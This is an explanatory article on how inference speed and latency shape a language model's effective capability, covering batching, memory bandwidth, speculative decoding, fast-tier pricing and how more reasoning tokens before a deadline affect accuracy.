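# Inference Speed and Latency as a Source of Effective AI Capability

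## What inference speed and latency are

Inference is running a trained AI model to get an output. It does not change the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds. The same model can run at very different speeds depending on the chips, the software and how many other people are using the same machine.

In *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026), OpenAI announced a faster service for its GPT-5.6 Sol model. It produces up to 750 tokens per second, where a token is a unit of text, often part of a word, that the model reads and produces. OpenAI says this is up to 14 times the speed of its standard service, which implies about 54 tokens per second for the standard one. Cerebras (2026), the chipmaker whose hardware runs the fast service, reports that the two services use the same architecture, weights, numerical precision and reasoning settings, and differ only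 in hardware.

Given the same question and enough time, then, the two services should give equally good answers. The fast one's only advantage may be that people wait less. OpenAI makes a larger claim, that at such speeds "new kinds of work become possible", such as diagnosing a system failure during the outage or answering a shopper's question before the shopper gives up. Judging that claim requires knowing what the wait consists of.

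### How a language model answers

A language model handles a request in two phases. In the first, called prefill, it processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel in a single pass. It stores intermediate results from this pass in the key-value cache so that it doesn't have to process the prompt again for each new token. In the second phase, called decode, the model generates its response one token at a time. Each new token depends on the ones before it, so in the basic case a thousand-token answer takes about a thousand passes through the model, one after another.

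The two phases have different limits. Prefill requires a lot of arithmetic, and its duration grows roughly in proportion to the length of the prompt, according to *Benchmarking Terminology for Large Language Model Serving* (Gaikwad, 2026), a draft vocabulary for the field. Decode requires little arithmetic per step but a lot of data movement, because the chip has to read the model's full weights and the growing cache from memory to produce each token. This is why buying more chips doesn't necessarily make an answer arrive sooner. Cerebras points out that a model split across several chips has to synchronise them at every layer, and that past some point the coordination an extra chip requires adds more time than its computation saves.

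### Four measures of speed

Time to first token is the wait between sending a request and receiving the first piece of output. It includes network travel time, any time in a queue, and prefill. Output speed is the number of tokens per second that one user receives once the answer has started. Response latency is the total time from the request, or the event that prompted it, to a usable response. Throughput is the total number of tokens per second that a machine produces for all its users.

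Throughput and output speed share a unit, and people confuse them easily. They can also move in opposite directions. A server normally works on many requests at once, in a batch, because reading the weights out of memory once can then yield a token for every request in the batch. *GPU-to-Grid* (2026), a paper on the electricity use of data centres, gives the relation as

throughput = batch size ÷ time between tokens.

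If a machine serving one user takes 10 milliseconds per token, that user gets 100 tokens per second, which is also the machine's throughput. If 64 users share the machine, each step, which produces one token for every user, might slow to 25 milliseconds. Throughput then rises more than 25-fold, to 2,560 tokens per second, but each user's speed falls to 40 tokens per second.

These numbers are invented, but real servers follow the same pattern. Measurements of four older open models in *SLIM* (2026) show throughput rising almost in proportion to batch size while batches are small. Throughput then levels off well before the machine runs out of memory, while response times keep climbing. In *InferenceX v2*, a benchmark of AI chips, Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026) compare choosing between throughput and response speed to choosing between a bus and a race car. The bus moves more people per hour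 at a lower cost each, but it stops often. A headline throughput figure therefore gives almost no information about how long any one person waits.

### Working out the wait

For a single request, the measures fit together in a simple formula:

response time = time to first token + (tokens written ÷ output speed).

Not counting the wait for the first token, a 2,000-token answer takes 37 seconds to generate at 54 tokens per second and 2.7 seconds at 750.

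The wait before the first token changes the comparison. Vercel's *GPT-6 Astra*, the cloud company's live listing for a newer OpenAI model, showed a latency of 3.4 seconds and 47 tokens per second at the standard speed. The totals below assume a 3.4-second wait for both services, though a faster service may well shorten it too.

| Tokens written | Total at 54 tokens/s | Total at 750 tokens/s | Speed-up |
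| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 4.3 s | 3.5 s | 1.2× |
| 2,000 | 40.4 s | 6.1 s | 6.7× |
| 20,000 | 373.8 s | 30.1 s | 12.4× |

A 14-fold gain in output speed therefore barely shortens the wait for a one-line reply, and the overall speedup approaches 14-fold only when the model writes a long output. The speedup is smaller still when the work involves more than writing. Cerebras, which has an interest in presenting its chips favorably, reports that the fast version of GPT-5.6 Sol finished a sample of professional tasks 5.6 times faster than the standard version, and hard exam questions 6.9 times faster.

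"Tokens written" has to include tokens that nobody reads. Current models often work a problem out in reasoning tokens before answering, and Alderson, a software developer who compares models by how fast they feel, observes that this increasingly takes up most of the model's time. Ordinary text already arrives faster than most people read. By Gaikwad's conversion, 20 tokens per second is about 900 English words a minute, so the standard GPT-5.6 Sol would be writing some 2,400. A further 14-fold increase would be largely wasted if the output were all prose for a human reader, but it shortens the wait when 1,800 of the 2,000 tokens are reasoning and the reader is waiting for the last 200.

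Papers and products use "latency", "throughput" and "tokens per second" inconsistently, as Gaikwad points out, so published speeds need careful reading. Patel and colleagues measure a user's speed from the gap between tokens, which leaves out the wait for the first token. NVIDIA's benchmarking guide, *Metrics*, divides the length of the output by the whole response time, including that wait. For the 2,000-token answer in the table, the first method gives 750 tokens per second and the second gives about 330. "Output speed" here always refers to the first measure.

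### Speed is not the same as price

Faster output usually costs more because a machine that serves fewer people at once can serve each of them faster. Providers sell fast tokens and cheap tokens as separate products. Anthropic's *Fast mode* offers the same Claude models at up to 2.5 times the output speed for a higher price, with no change in what the models can do and little change in the time to first token. With OpenAI's *Batch API*, customers submit a file of requests, pay half the usual price and get the results within 24 hours. The price of a speed tier can also change. According to OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, the Ultrafast tier of GPT-6.2 Astra costs three times the standard rate through February 2027 and six times the standard rate from March 1.

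Cheaper tokens can improve results because the same money buys more of them, so a model can reason for longer or make ten attempts at a problem instead of one. But a lower price doesn't shorten the time a single chain of reasoning takes. Ten copies of the standard GPT-5.6 Sol running side by side produce ten 2,000-token answers in 37 seconds, but they can't produce one such answer in four seconds, because each token depends on the one before it. If a benefit would also appear with cheaper tokens or with more copies at the old speed, it is not a benefit of speed itself.

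### What a faster answer can change

The simplest effect of speed is getting the same result sooner. Suppose a tenant asks for a plain summary of a lease that is due to be signed next week, and the summary takes six seconds instead of forty. Someone who makes two hundred such requests a day would save nearly two hours, but this tenant gets the same summary and would have had it well before the signing either way.

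When the time is fixed and the model can use all of it, speed can instead produce a better result by the same deadline. A deadline is the moment after which a response is worth little or nothing. Suppose a traveller on a platform has ten seconds to decide whether to board a train. If the first token takes 3.4 seconds to arrive, the standard service has time to write about 350 tokens, and the fast one almost 5,000. The extra tokens might let the model compare several routes and their connections instead of looking at one timetable.

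Whether the extra tokens improve the answer depends on the task. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) ran one small model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,319 school mathematics problems and varied only the maximum number of tokens per answer.

| Token limit | Correct answers | Responses cut off by the limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 0.08% | 100% |
| 256 | 51.55% | 59.2% |
| 512 | 92.04% | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 93.18% | 0.2% |

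Verma set limits in tokens, which can be converted to seconds using the output speed. Given five seconds, the model could write 270 tokens at 54 tokens per second and would get about half of the problems right. At 750 tokens per second, the same model with identical weights could write 3,750 tokens, far more than it needs, and would get about 93% right.

I wouldn't read too much into the size of that jump. Most of the failures at 256 tokens are answers that the limit cut off, and a model that planned for a short answer might have done better. In a separate run with the model's reasoning mode on, accuracy was even lower, at 8.4%, because the reasoning used up all 256 tokens and no answer followed. Going from 512 to 1,024 tokens added barely one percentage point, because nearly every answer was already complete at 512. On problems like these, extra speed helps a lot until the model can finish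 its answer, and very little after that.

Finally, some results have value only if they arrive in time. A driver needs to hear "turn left here" before the junction. Ten metres past it, the instruction is useless, however carefully the route was chosen. Unlike the traveller, who could have settled for a hastier answer, the driver either gets the instruction in time or doesn't. Many of the uses OpenAI lists for its fast service are of this kind, or close to it, such as resolving a caller's problem without interrupting the conversation.

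Rearranging the formula gives the speed that such a task requires:

minimum output speed = tokens needed ÷ (deadline − time to first token).

If a task needs 2,000 tokens within ten seconds, and the first token takes 3.4 seconds, the model has to write at least 303 tokens per second. GPT-5.6 Sol misses this deadline at 54 tokens per second and meets it at 750. It would also meet it at 310, so the other 440 tokens per second are unnecessary for this task. If the deadline were three seconds, the model would miss it at any output speed unless the first token arrived sooner.

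These cases all involve effective capability, which is what a system achieves in use under the time and cost limits that apply. It differs from what the model would eventually answer with no time limit, which is roughly what people mean when they ask how capable a model is. Changing the hardware affects only effective capability, so Cerebras can be right that the fast GPT-5.6 Sol has the same capabilities as the standard one, and OpenAI can be right that it makes new work possible. Whether such a gain also advances the capability frontier, the most that any existing AI system can do, depends on how one defines the frontier, and people disagree about that. Effective capability also depends on the situation. GPT-5.6 Sol has the same effective capability at 54 tokens per second as at 750 for the tenant with the lease, but it may well not for the traveller on the platform.

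## How models are made to answer faster

Decode repeatedly reads the model's weights from memory, so engineers can make a model write faster by speeding up the reads or getting more tokens from each one. Some methods leave the model's answers unchanged, and others replace the model.

### The bandwidth ceiling

To produce a token, a chip uses each of the model's weights in one multiplication and one addition. If each weight takes up one byte, the chip does two arithmetic operations for every byte it reads. A current GPU, the type of processor that runs most AI models, can do more than 1,000 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from its main memory, according to *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. So when a GPU serves one person, its arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

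Memory therefore sets the pace. The chip can't finish a token before it has read every weight that the token needs, so

output speed ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of active weights,

where memory bandwidth is the number of bytes the chip can read per second. Take a model with 100 billion active weights at one byte each, on a chip that reads 8 terabytes per second, which is about what one of NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs can do. Reading 100 gigabytes takes 12.5 milliseconds, so the chip can't write more than 80 tokens per second for one user, however fast its arithmetic is. The real speed will be lower, because the chip also has to read the user's key-value cache. If a long conversation has built up a 25-gigabyte cache, the ceiling drops to 64.

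The word "active" matters because many large models are mixtures of experts. Each of their layers contains many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. VentureBeat (2026) reports that Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, has a trillion weights but uses only 32 billion per token. At half a byte per weight, that is 16 gigabytes per token, which limits the same chip to 500 tokens per second. If every token needed all trillion weights, the limit would be 16 tokens per second.

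### Splitting the model over several chips

Eight chips have eight times the bandwidth of one. If each holds an eighth of every layer, together they can read the 100 gigabytes in about 1.6 milliseconds, and the ceiling rises to 640 tokens per second. But each chip then has only part of each layer's result, so the chips have to exchange and add up their parts before the next layer can begin. Suppose the model has 100 layers with two exchanges each, and an exchange takes 10 microseconds among eight chips and 20 among 64.

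| Chips | Reading weights | Exchanging results | Time per token | Output speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 12.5 ms | 0 | 12.5 ms | 80 tokens/s |
| 8 | 1.6 ms | 2.0 ms | 3.6 ms | 281 tokens/s |
| 64 | 0.2 ms | 4.0 ms | 4.2 ms | 238 tokens/s |

The exchange times are invented, but they show how the crossover that Cerebras describes arises. Eight chips are 3.5 times as fast as one, but 64 are slower than eight. With a better network between the chips, the crossover happens at a larger number of chips.

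Engineers can instead give each chip a run of whole layers, so that a token passes from one chip to the next. This needs far less communication, but it doesn't raise the bandwidth ceiling for a single user, because the chips read their shares of the model one after another and the reading still takes 12.5 milliseconds in total. It does make room for a bigger model, and it lets each chip work on a different user's token at the same time. Neither way of splitting a model changes its answers.

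### Serving fewer people at once

The simplest way to speed up a shared machine is to put fewer people on it. Everyone in a batch shares one reading of the weights, but the chip has to read each person's cache separately. If each cache is one gigabyte, each user adds 0.125 milliseconds to the 12.5 that the weights take. For the single chip in the example, and counting only the time spent reading memory, this gives:

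| Users in the batch | Time per step | Speed for each user | Throughput |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 12.6 ms | 79 tokens/s | 79 tokens/s |
| 16 | 14.5 ms | 69 tokens/s | 1,103 tokens/s |
| 64 | 20.5 ms | 49 tokens/s | 3,122 tokens/s |
| 160 | 32.5 ms | 31 tokens/s | 4,923 tokens/s |

Cutting the batch from 160 users to 16 makes each user's tokens arrive 2.2 times as fast, but the machine produces 78% fewer tokens overall. The operator would have to charge about 4.5 times as much per token to earn the same revenue. Going from 16 users to one adds only another 15% to the speed and cuts throughput by a factor of 14, so it is rarely worthwhile.

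Batch size does not affect the quality of the answers, because the model is the same. Rounding errors can vary with the batch, however, so the wording of a reply may differ slightly from one run to the next.

Better hardware eases this tradeoff, and it helps most at high speeds. Xie and colleagues report that in SemiAnalysis's own InferenceX tests, a system of 72 linked Blackwell GPUs had 20 times the throughput of the older H100 chips when each user received 40 tokens per second, and 100 times the throughput at 120 tokens per second.

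### Keeping the weights on the chip

A GPU keeps the model's weights in separate memory chips beside the processor. Memory built into the processor, called SRAM, is much faster but takes up far more silicon per byte. Cerebras and Groq make chips that keep the weights entirely in SRAM, which doesn't change the weights or the model's answers.

Cerebras's processor is a whole silicon wafer about the size of a dinner plate. It has 44 gigabytes of SRAM with a combined bandwidth of 21 petabytes per second, about 2,600 times that of the GPU in the example. By the formula, this would allow 210,000 tokens per second for the 100-billion-weight model, but real speeds are in the hundreds or low thousands. The wafer reaches its combined bandwidth only when all 900,000 cores read at once, and a single token keeps only some of them busy. Other delays also matter more when reading is this fast.

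One of those delays comes from spreading a model over many wafers. A large model needs many because each wafer has less than a sixth of the memory of a Blackwell Ultra GPU, which has 288 gigabytes. (The example model would fill 200 of Groq's chips, which hold only half a gigabyte each.) A wafer's connections to the outside carry just 150 gigabytes per second, too little for constant exchanges within each layer. Cerebras therefore uses the assembly-line arrangement, in which each crossing from one wafer to the next adds a fixed delay to every token. GPT-5.6 Sol runs this way. Cerebras states that the model is too large for a single chip, although The Next Web's *OpenAI's new Ultrafast mode runs GPT-5.6 Sol 14 times faster* suggests that it sits on one.

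The best independent evidence that on-chip memory speeds up inference comes from Kimi K2.6, which Cerebras runs on about 20 of its systems. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI services, measured 981 tokens per second, VentureBeat reports. That was 6.7 times the speed of the fastest GPU-based cloud (about 146 tokens per second) and 23 times that of the median provider (about 43). For a 10,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer, the full response, including the reasoning, took 5.6 seconds on Cerebras and 163.7 seconds on Moonshot's own service. On-chip memory doesn't account for the whole difference, because Cerebras also used speculative decoding, and GPU providers could have increased their speed by serving fewer people at once.

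On-chip memory is also expensive. Xie and colleagues calculate that about a million dollars buys either one wafer system or 16 NVIDIA GPUs. By their figures, the wafer can do only slightly more arithmetic than one of those GPUs (though the GPU figure is for less precise numbers), and the 16 GPUs together have about a hundred times as much memory for weights and caches as the wafer. The memory shortage is most serious in long conversations. In a sample of about 432,000 requests from coding agents, the median prompt was roughly 96,000 tokens. Almost half the requests exceeded 128,000 tokens, the most that Cerebras's public service accepted at the time.

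Xie and colleagues concluded in May 2026 that the design makes it hard to serve large models economically. Cerebras has since put K2.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol into service, which shows that it can run large models, but not whether it can do so economically. The next generation of chips may not help much, because SRAM cells have almost stopped shrinking and the wafer gained only 10% more memory in its last redesign.

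### Getting several tokens from one reading

The bandwidth ceiling holds only if a chip produces one token each time it reads the weights. Speculative decoding can produce several. A small, fast draft model guesses the next few tokens, say four, and the large model checks them all in a single pass, in parallel, as it does with a prompt. The large model keeps the guesses before the first one it rejects, replaces that one with its own token, and discards the rest. If it accepts all four, the same pass also supplies a fifth token. Each pass therefore yields between one and five tokens from one reading of the large model's weights.

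With the right acceptance rule, every possible answer is exactly as likely as it would be from the large model alone. A language model normally draws each token at random from a set of probabilities. Let p be the probability that the large model gives the guessed token, and q the probability that the draft model gave it. The system accepts the guess with probability p ÷ q, or always if p is larger than q. If it rejects the guess, it draws a replacement from the tokens to which the large model gives a higher probability than the draft model did, in proportion to the difference.

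Suppose the next word is either "cat" or "dog". The draft model picks "cat" 80% of the time, while the large model would pick it 60% of the time. The system accepts every "dog" the draft model proposes and three quarters of the "cats", and it replaces each rejected "cat" with "dog". The final output is therefore "cat" 60% of the time (0.8 × 0.75) and "dog" 40% of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25), exactly matching the large model's probabilities.

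The gain depends on how often the guesses are right. If each of k guesses has an independent chance a of acceptance, a pass yields on average

(1 − aᵏ⁺¹) ÷ (1 − a) tokens.

With four guesses at a time, speculative decoding produces an average of 3.4 tokens per pass of the large model at an acceptance rate of 80% and 1.9 at 50%, not counting drafting time. The speedup is therefore greater for predictable text, such as boilerplate code, where more guesses are accepted. The method also works best with small batches, which leave more arithmetic units idle and available to check guesses. Some versions save more time by accepting guesses that are merely close to what the large model would have written, which changes the output slightly.

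### Changing the weights or the model

Another way to raise the ceiling is quantization, which stores each weight in less memory. Using half a byte per weight instead of a whole byte halves the data that must be read, so the example model could write 160 tokens per second instead of 80. Half a byte can represent only 16 values, so most weights have to be rounded, which slightly changes the model's answers. The loss in quality is often too small to notice at one byte per weight but harder to avoid at half a byte. Developers can reduce it by applying the rounding during training.

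Whether quantization changes a model depends on the precision the model started with. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 with 4-bit weights, so Cerebras loses no precision by storing them that way. Cerebras reports that it runs GPT-5.6 Sol at the same precision as the standard service. If that is accurate, quantization explains none of the 14-fold speed-up.

Diffusion language models can generate several tokens at once instead of one after another. Such a model starts with a block of blanks and predicts all of them at once. It keeps the predictions it gives the highest probability and repeats the process with the remaining blanks. If it fills 256 blanks in 16 passes, it produces an average of 16 tokens per pass. Tokens chosen in the same pass may not fit together. If a sentence could name either New York or Los Angeles, a model that fills in both words at once might write "New Angeles". More passes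 reduce such errors but slow the model down. A diffusion model is trained separately rather than being a faster version of an existing model, so its answers may be better or worse.

The most familiar way to get faster answers is to use a smaller model. A model with 10 billion active weights can generate at most 800 tokens per second on the chip that limits the 100-billion-weight model to 80. Developers often make small models by distillation, training them to imitate a larger model's outputs. Distilled models can do well on routine work, but they are usually weaker than the original on hard problems. OpenAI says that real-time speed used to require a smaller or more specialised model, and it runs one such model, GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, on Cerebras's wafers. When a small model does better than a large one because it responds sooner, that is evidence that speed matters, but the result reflects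 both the benefit of speed and the disadvantage of a weaker model.

### What fast service costs

Providers rarely disclose which of these methods they use. Anthropic describes its fast mode only as the same model in a configuration that prioritizes speed over cost efficiency. That description is consistent with smaller batches, but it could also cover other methods. The mode's focus on output speed rather than time to first token makes sense because prefill already keeps the arithmetic units busy, so methods that speed up memory reads or share each read among fewer users do little to shorten it.

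The software developer Willison (2026), in *Claude*, noted that when fast mode launched for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it cost six times the standard price for 2.5 times the speed. It now costs twice the standard price. Anthropic charges $50 per million output tokens for fast Opus 4.8, and claudefa.st, an unofficial guide, lists the standard price as $25. Fast mode also costs twice the standard price on the newer Opus 5.5 and, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, on the company's most capable generally available model.

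| Service | Standard price | Fast price | Price multiple | Advertised speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6 fast mode, at launch | $25 | $150 | 6× | 2.5× |
| Opus 4.8 fast mode | $25 | $50 | 2× | up to 2.5× |
| Opus 5.5 fast mode | $20 | $40 | 2× | up to 2.5× |
| Fable 5.2 fast mode | $40 | $80 | 2× | up to 2.5× |
| GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast | $50 | $300 | 6× | up to 8× |

Prices are per million output tokens. Anthropic hasn't explained the drop from six to two, which doesn't necessarily mean that fast tokens became three times cheaper to produce. Xie and colleagues believed that fast Opus 4.6 was Anthropic's highest-margin product, so the launch price may have reflected what customers would pay. In April, 80% of SemiAnalysis's AI spending went to fast Opus 4.6.

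Customers don't always get the advertised speed, which is a maximum. Xie and colleagues used data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many AI providers, and found that standard Opus 4.6 ran at about 40 tokens per second. The fast version at first ran at more than 100 but later slowed to about 70, so customers were paying six times the price for 1.75 times the speed. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists a standard speed of 52.8 tokens per second for the newer Opus 5, so fast mode would run at about 130 if it delivered the full 2.5-fold gain.

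OpenAI sells a similar service. *Fast mode for API Customers* advertises up to 2.5 times the standard speed on GPT-5.6 Sol, or about 135 tokens per second, but OpenAI guarantees enterprise customers only 80 tokens per second. For the newer GPT-6 Astra, the *Fast mode FAQ* states that there is no speed guarantee.

Switching to a faster service partway through a task can cost extra. Anthropic keeps separate caches for fast and standard requests, so a user who turns on fast mode mid-conversation pays the full fast price for all the text so far. For a 200,000-token conversation with Fable 5.2, that is $3.20 before the model writes a reply, compared with four cents to read the same text from the standard cache.

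### The Ultrafast tier

OpenAI's Ultrafast mode began on August 13, 2026, as a preview of GPT-5.6 Sol for a small group of customers. OpenAI and Cerebras say it generates up to 750 tokens per second. Cerebras claims that the service runs 11 times faster than Claude Fable 5 and five times faster than Opus 4.8 in fast mode. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026) cites Artificial Analysis for the Claude speeds. The comparison probably favors Cerebras, because it sets the company's stated maximum for its own service against an outside firm's figures for its competitors.

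On October 1 OpenAI extended Ultrafast to GPT-6 Astra, this time on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs. Harris (2026), in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, reports speeds of up to eight times the standard. NVIDIA published the piece, which gives no figure in tokens per second. Vercel lists the standard speed as 47 tokens per second, which would imply a maximum of about 375. If that is right, a provider can reach several hundred tokens per second on a leading model without keeping its weights in on-chip memory. Harris attributes the speed to improvements in inference software, some of which OpenAI made with the help of its own models.

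OpenAI lists GPT-6 Astra at a standard price of $50 per million output tokens and charges six times that for Ultrafast. Fast Opus 4.6 launched at the same multiple, but with a much smaller advertised speed-up. OpenAI also offers Ultrafast for GPT-6.1 Sol. Its newest flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on November 17 with a standard price of $40, according to the price tracker *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026). At OpenAI's announced multiples, Ultrafast output from that model costs $120 per million tokens through February 2027 and $240 after that.

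Even customers who would pay such prices can't always get the service, because providers ration the limited capacity on their fast machines. Anthropic sets separate usage limits for fast mode. OpenAI may move some Fast mode requests to the standard service if a customer's traffic grows too quickly while the fast service is under strain. Cerebras kept Kimi K2.6 off its public service because a single user there could take over the whole cluster, its director of product marketing, James Wang, told VentureBeat. Wang said that Cerebras's prices are usually in the middle to upper part of the range for GPU services, but that running K2.6 left no room for six other large models.

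## More reasoning before a fixed deadline

When an answer is due at a fixed time, a faster service lets the model generate more tokens before the deadline. How much this improves the answer depends on how many extra tokens fit and whether the model can use them.

### The reasoning budget

Before the deadline, a model has to get through the wait before the first token (the overhead), its reasoning, and the answer itself. The room for reasoning is therefore

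reasoning budget = output speed × (deadline − overhead) − answer length.

With one second of overhead and a 500-token answer, the budgets for GPT-5.6 Sol are:

| Deadline | At 54 tokens/s | At 750 tokens/s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 seconds | none | 6,250 tokens |
| 1 minute | about 2,700 tokens | 43,750 tokens |

In ten seconds the standard service can write only 486 tokens, too few for the 500-token answer even with no reasoning. With a minute, the fast service has 16 times the reasoning budget despite being only 14 times as fast, because both services spend the same 500 tokens on the answer. *The Deadline Dividend* (2026), an unsigned essay from Deadline / Dividend that uses the same formula, gives the speed-up needed to multiply a reasoning budget of B tokens by m as (mB + A) ÷ (B + A), where A is the answer's length in tokens. Quadrupling the standard service's one-minute budget takes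 a speed-up of 3.5.

The exact speed matters when time is this short. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs GPT-5.6 Sol* lists the standard service at 69 to 75 tokens per second, faster than the 54 in the table. At 75 tokens per second, the ten-second deadline leaves 175 tokens for reasoning.

GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting writes about 15,000 tokens per task on a broad set of tests, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026). That takes 20 seconds at 750 tokens per second and over four and a half minutes at 54. If the deadline falls between those two times, only the faster service can finish a task of that length.

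### How accuracy grows with reasoning

Many models let the user choose how much they reason. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the accuracy of the larger of two open-weight models at three settings, without tools:

| Test | Low | Medium | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 50.4% | 80.0% | 92.5% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 67.1% | 73.1% | 80.1% |
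| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 5.2% | 8.6% | 14.9% |
| MMLU (broad academic knowledge) | 85.9% | 88.0% | 90.0% |

OpenAI describes the returns on most tasks as log-linear, meaning each doubling of tokens adds roughly the same number of points. Newer models can gain less at the highest settings. On Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a composite of nine tests, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 42 without reasoning and then 51, 56, 57, 59 and 61 at successively higher reasoning settings.

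Accuracy rises with the token limit partly because more solutions fit. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) treats accuracy under a token limit as the model's accuracy without a limit multiplied by the chance that a solution fits. If a model can eventually solve 80% of a set of problems, and half of its solutions take fewer than 2,000 tokens, it gets 40% right at a 2,000-token limit. Accuracy rises steeply when the limit is near the length of a typical solution and levels off once nearly every solution fits.

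More reasoning tokens can raise a model's accuracy, but the gains eventually level off. *CurveBench* (2026) tests whether a model can work out how closed curves in a picture are nested. Doubling the token limit from about 8,000 to 16,000 raised the accuracy of the small model Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking from 2.8% to 21.7% on the easy set, but only from 4.6% to 7.9% on the hard one. In *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model kept finding more correct answers until about 10,000 reasoning tokens, and a 70-billion-parameter one until about 20,000.

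Gains level off much sooner on easier problems. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) reports no measurable gain beyond 256 reasoning tokens on school mathematics or MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Verma's model did far worse at a limit of 256 tokens, probably because that limit covered the whole response, not only the reasoning.

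How much extra reasoning helps depends on the model as well as the problem. On the easy tasks in *BeyondBench* (2025), more reasoning raised the small GPT-5-nano's score from 52% to 96%, while the full GPT-5 scored about 97% at every reasoning budget. Reasoning also can't supply a fact that the model never learned. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at a higher reasoning setting, with almost no change in accuracy on factual questions.

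Even where more reasoning would help, a model may not use all the tokens it is allowed. *ReasonLab* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, found that turning reasoning on added 12.7 points for GPT-5.4, but raising the limit from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens added at most 2.1 points for any of four model families. At an intermediate setting, the models averaged between 590 and 1,611 reasoning tokens per question, at most a fifth of what they were allowed. If a model stops at 1,600 tokens, faster inference that allows 6,250 tokens before the deadline only makes the answer arrive sooner.

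### What a speed-up adds

Where returns are log-linear, the value of a speed-up follows directly. Let accuracy with a reasoning budget of B tokens be

accuracy = a + b ln B,

where a and b are constants for a given model and test. Multiplying the budget by k changes accuracy by

(a + b ln kB) − (a + b ln B) = b ln k.

The gain doesn't depend on B, so a given multiple of the budget adds the same number of points anywhere on this part of the curve. If each doubling adds five points, b is about 7.2, and a 14-fold increase adds 19 points whether the model starts with 500 tokens or 2,000. Going from 14-fold to 28-fold adds only five more. The formula fails at both ends of the curve. Near the smallest usable budget, where few solutions fit, a doubling can add far more, as on the easy CurveBench set. Once the curve is flat, b is effectively zero and extra speed adds nothing.

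Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show this with a curve based on wall-clock time in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*. They ran s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model, on MATH-500 at four response lengths, with and without speculative decoding, which made the model about 1.7 times as fast.

| Time per problem | Normal speed | With speculative decoding | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
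| About 95 s | 75.0% | 83.4% | 8.4 points |
| About 160 s | 83.4% | 84.9% | 1.5 points |
| About 280 s | 84.9% | 85.4% | 0.5 points |

In each row, the faster version had time for twice the response length. It gained a lot going from 1,024 tokens to 2,048, and almost nothing from 4,096 to 8,192. Dividing each gain by ln 2 gives a b of about 12, then 2, then 0.7, so a single logarithmic curve doesn't fit the whole range. With those values, a 1.7-fold increase in tokens would add 6.7, 1.2 and 0.4 points. The actual gains were somewhat larger because doubling the length made the normal version take only 1.5 to 1.8 times as long, so a 1.7-fold speed-up allowed roughly a full doubling.

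This is good evidence that speed alone can raise the accuracy a model reaches by a deadline, because the model, the problems and the answering method stayed the same. But it comes from one fairly small model and mathematics problems that leading models now solve easily.

More time also helps on ExploitGym, a harder test in which a model has hours to turn real software vulnerabilities into working attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 24.9% of the tasks with a two-hour limit and 33.7% with a six-hour limit, according to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT‑5.6* (2026). If every part of the work ran three times as fast, the model could reach the six-hour result in two hours, a gain of 8.8 percentage points. Faster token generation alone would help less, because the model also has to run programs and wait for them. OpenAI ran this test on an early service that was faster than its public one. When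 it converted the times to public speeds, some runs exceeded the limit, so a customer with a real two-hour deadline might get a lower score.

### Work that has to happen in order

Extra copies of a model can replace a faster one only if they can divide the work. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* that much important work can't be divided this way, and they use Sudoku as an illustration. Several people could fill in different blanks of an easy puzzle at the same time, but in a hard puzzle each blank depends on others, so extra people would mostly wait.

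The formal version of the argument comes from complexity theory, which separates the depth of a computation (how many steps must follow one another) from its width (how many operations run at the same time). Liu and colleagues call a problem of size N parallel if it can be solved with width that grows like a power of N and depth that grows only like a power of log N, and inherently serial if it can't. They assume, as most theorists do, that some problems with efficient step-by-step solutions are inherently serial.

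One of their examples is Rule 110, a row of cells that all update at once, each based on its own state and those of its two neighbours. Eight simple rules determine every update, but if the assumption is right, no practical number of processors can compute the result of a long run of updates in only a few steps.

A language model has a fixed number of layers, so a single pass through it has a fixed depth. Reasoning tokens add depth because each pass can build on the tokens before it. A hundred copies that each write 1,000 tokens in parallel produce 100,000 tokens, but no chain of reasoning is longer than 1,000 tokens. One copy running ten times as fast produces 10,000 tokens in the same time, all in a single chain. If a problem needs 5,000 tokens of sequential reasoning, only the fast copy can solve it by the deadline.

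The argument also applies to diffusion models, which gain speed by filling in many tokens at once. Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, such a model can't solve inherently serial problems no matter how many times it repeats the refinement step. A diffusion model that writes more tokens per second may therefore not do more sequential reasoning. The theorem doesn't cover every design, and it excludes cases where the solution itself gets more complex as the problem grows.

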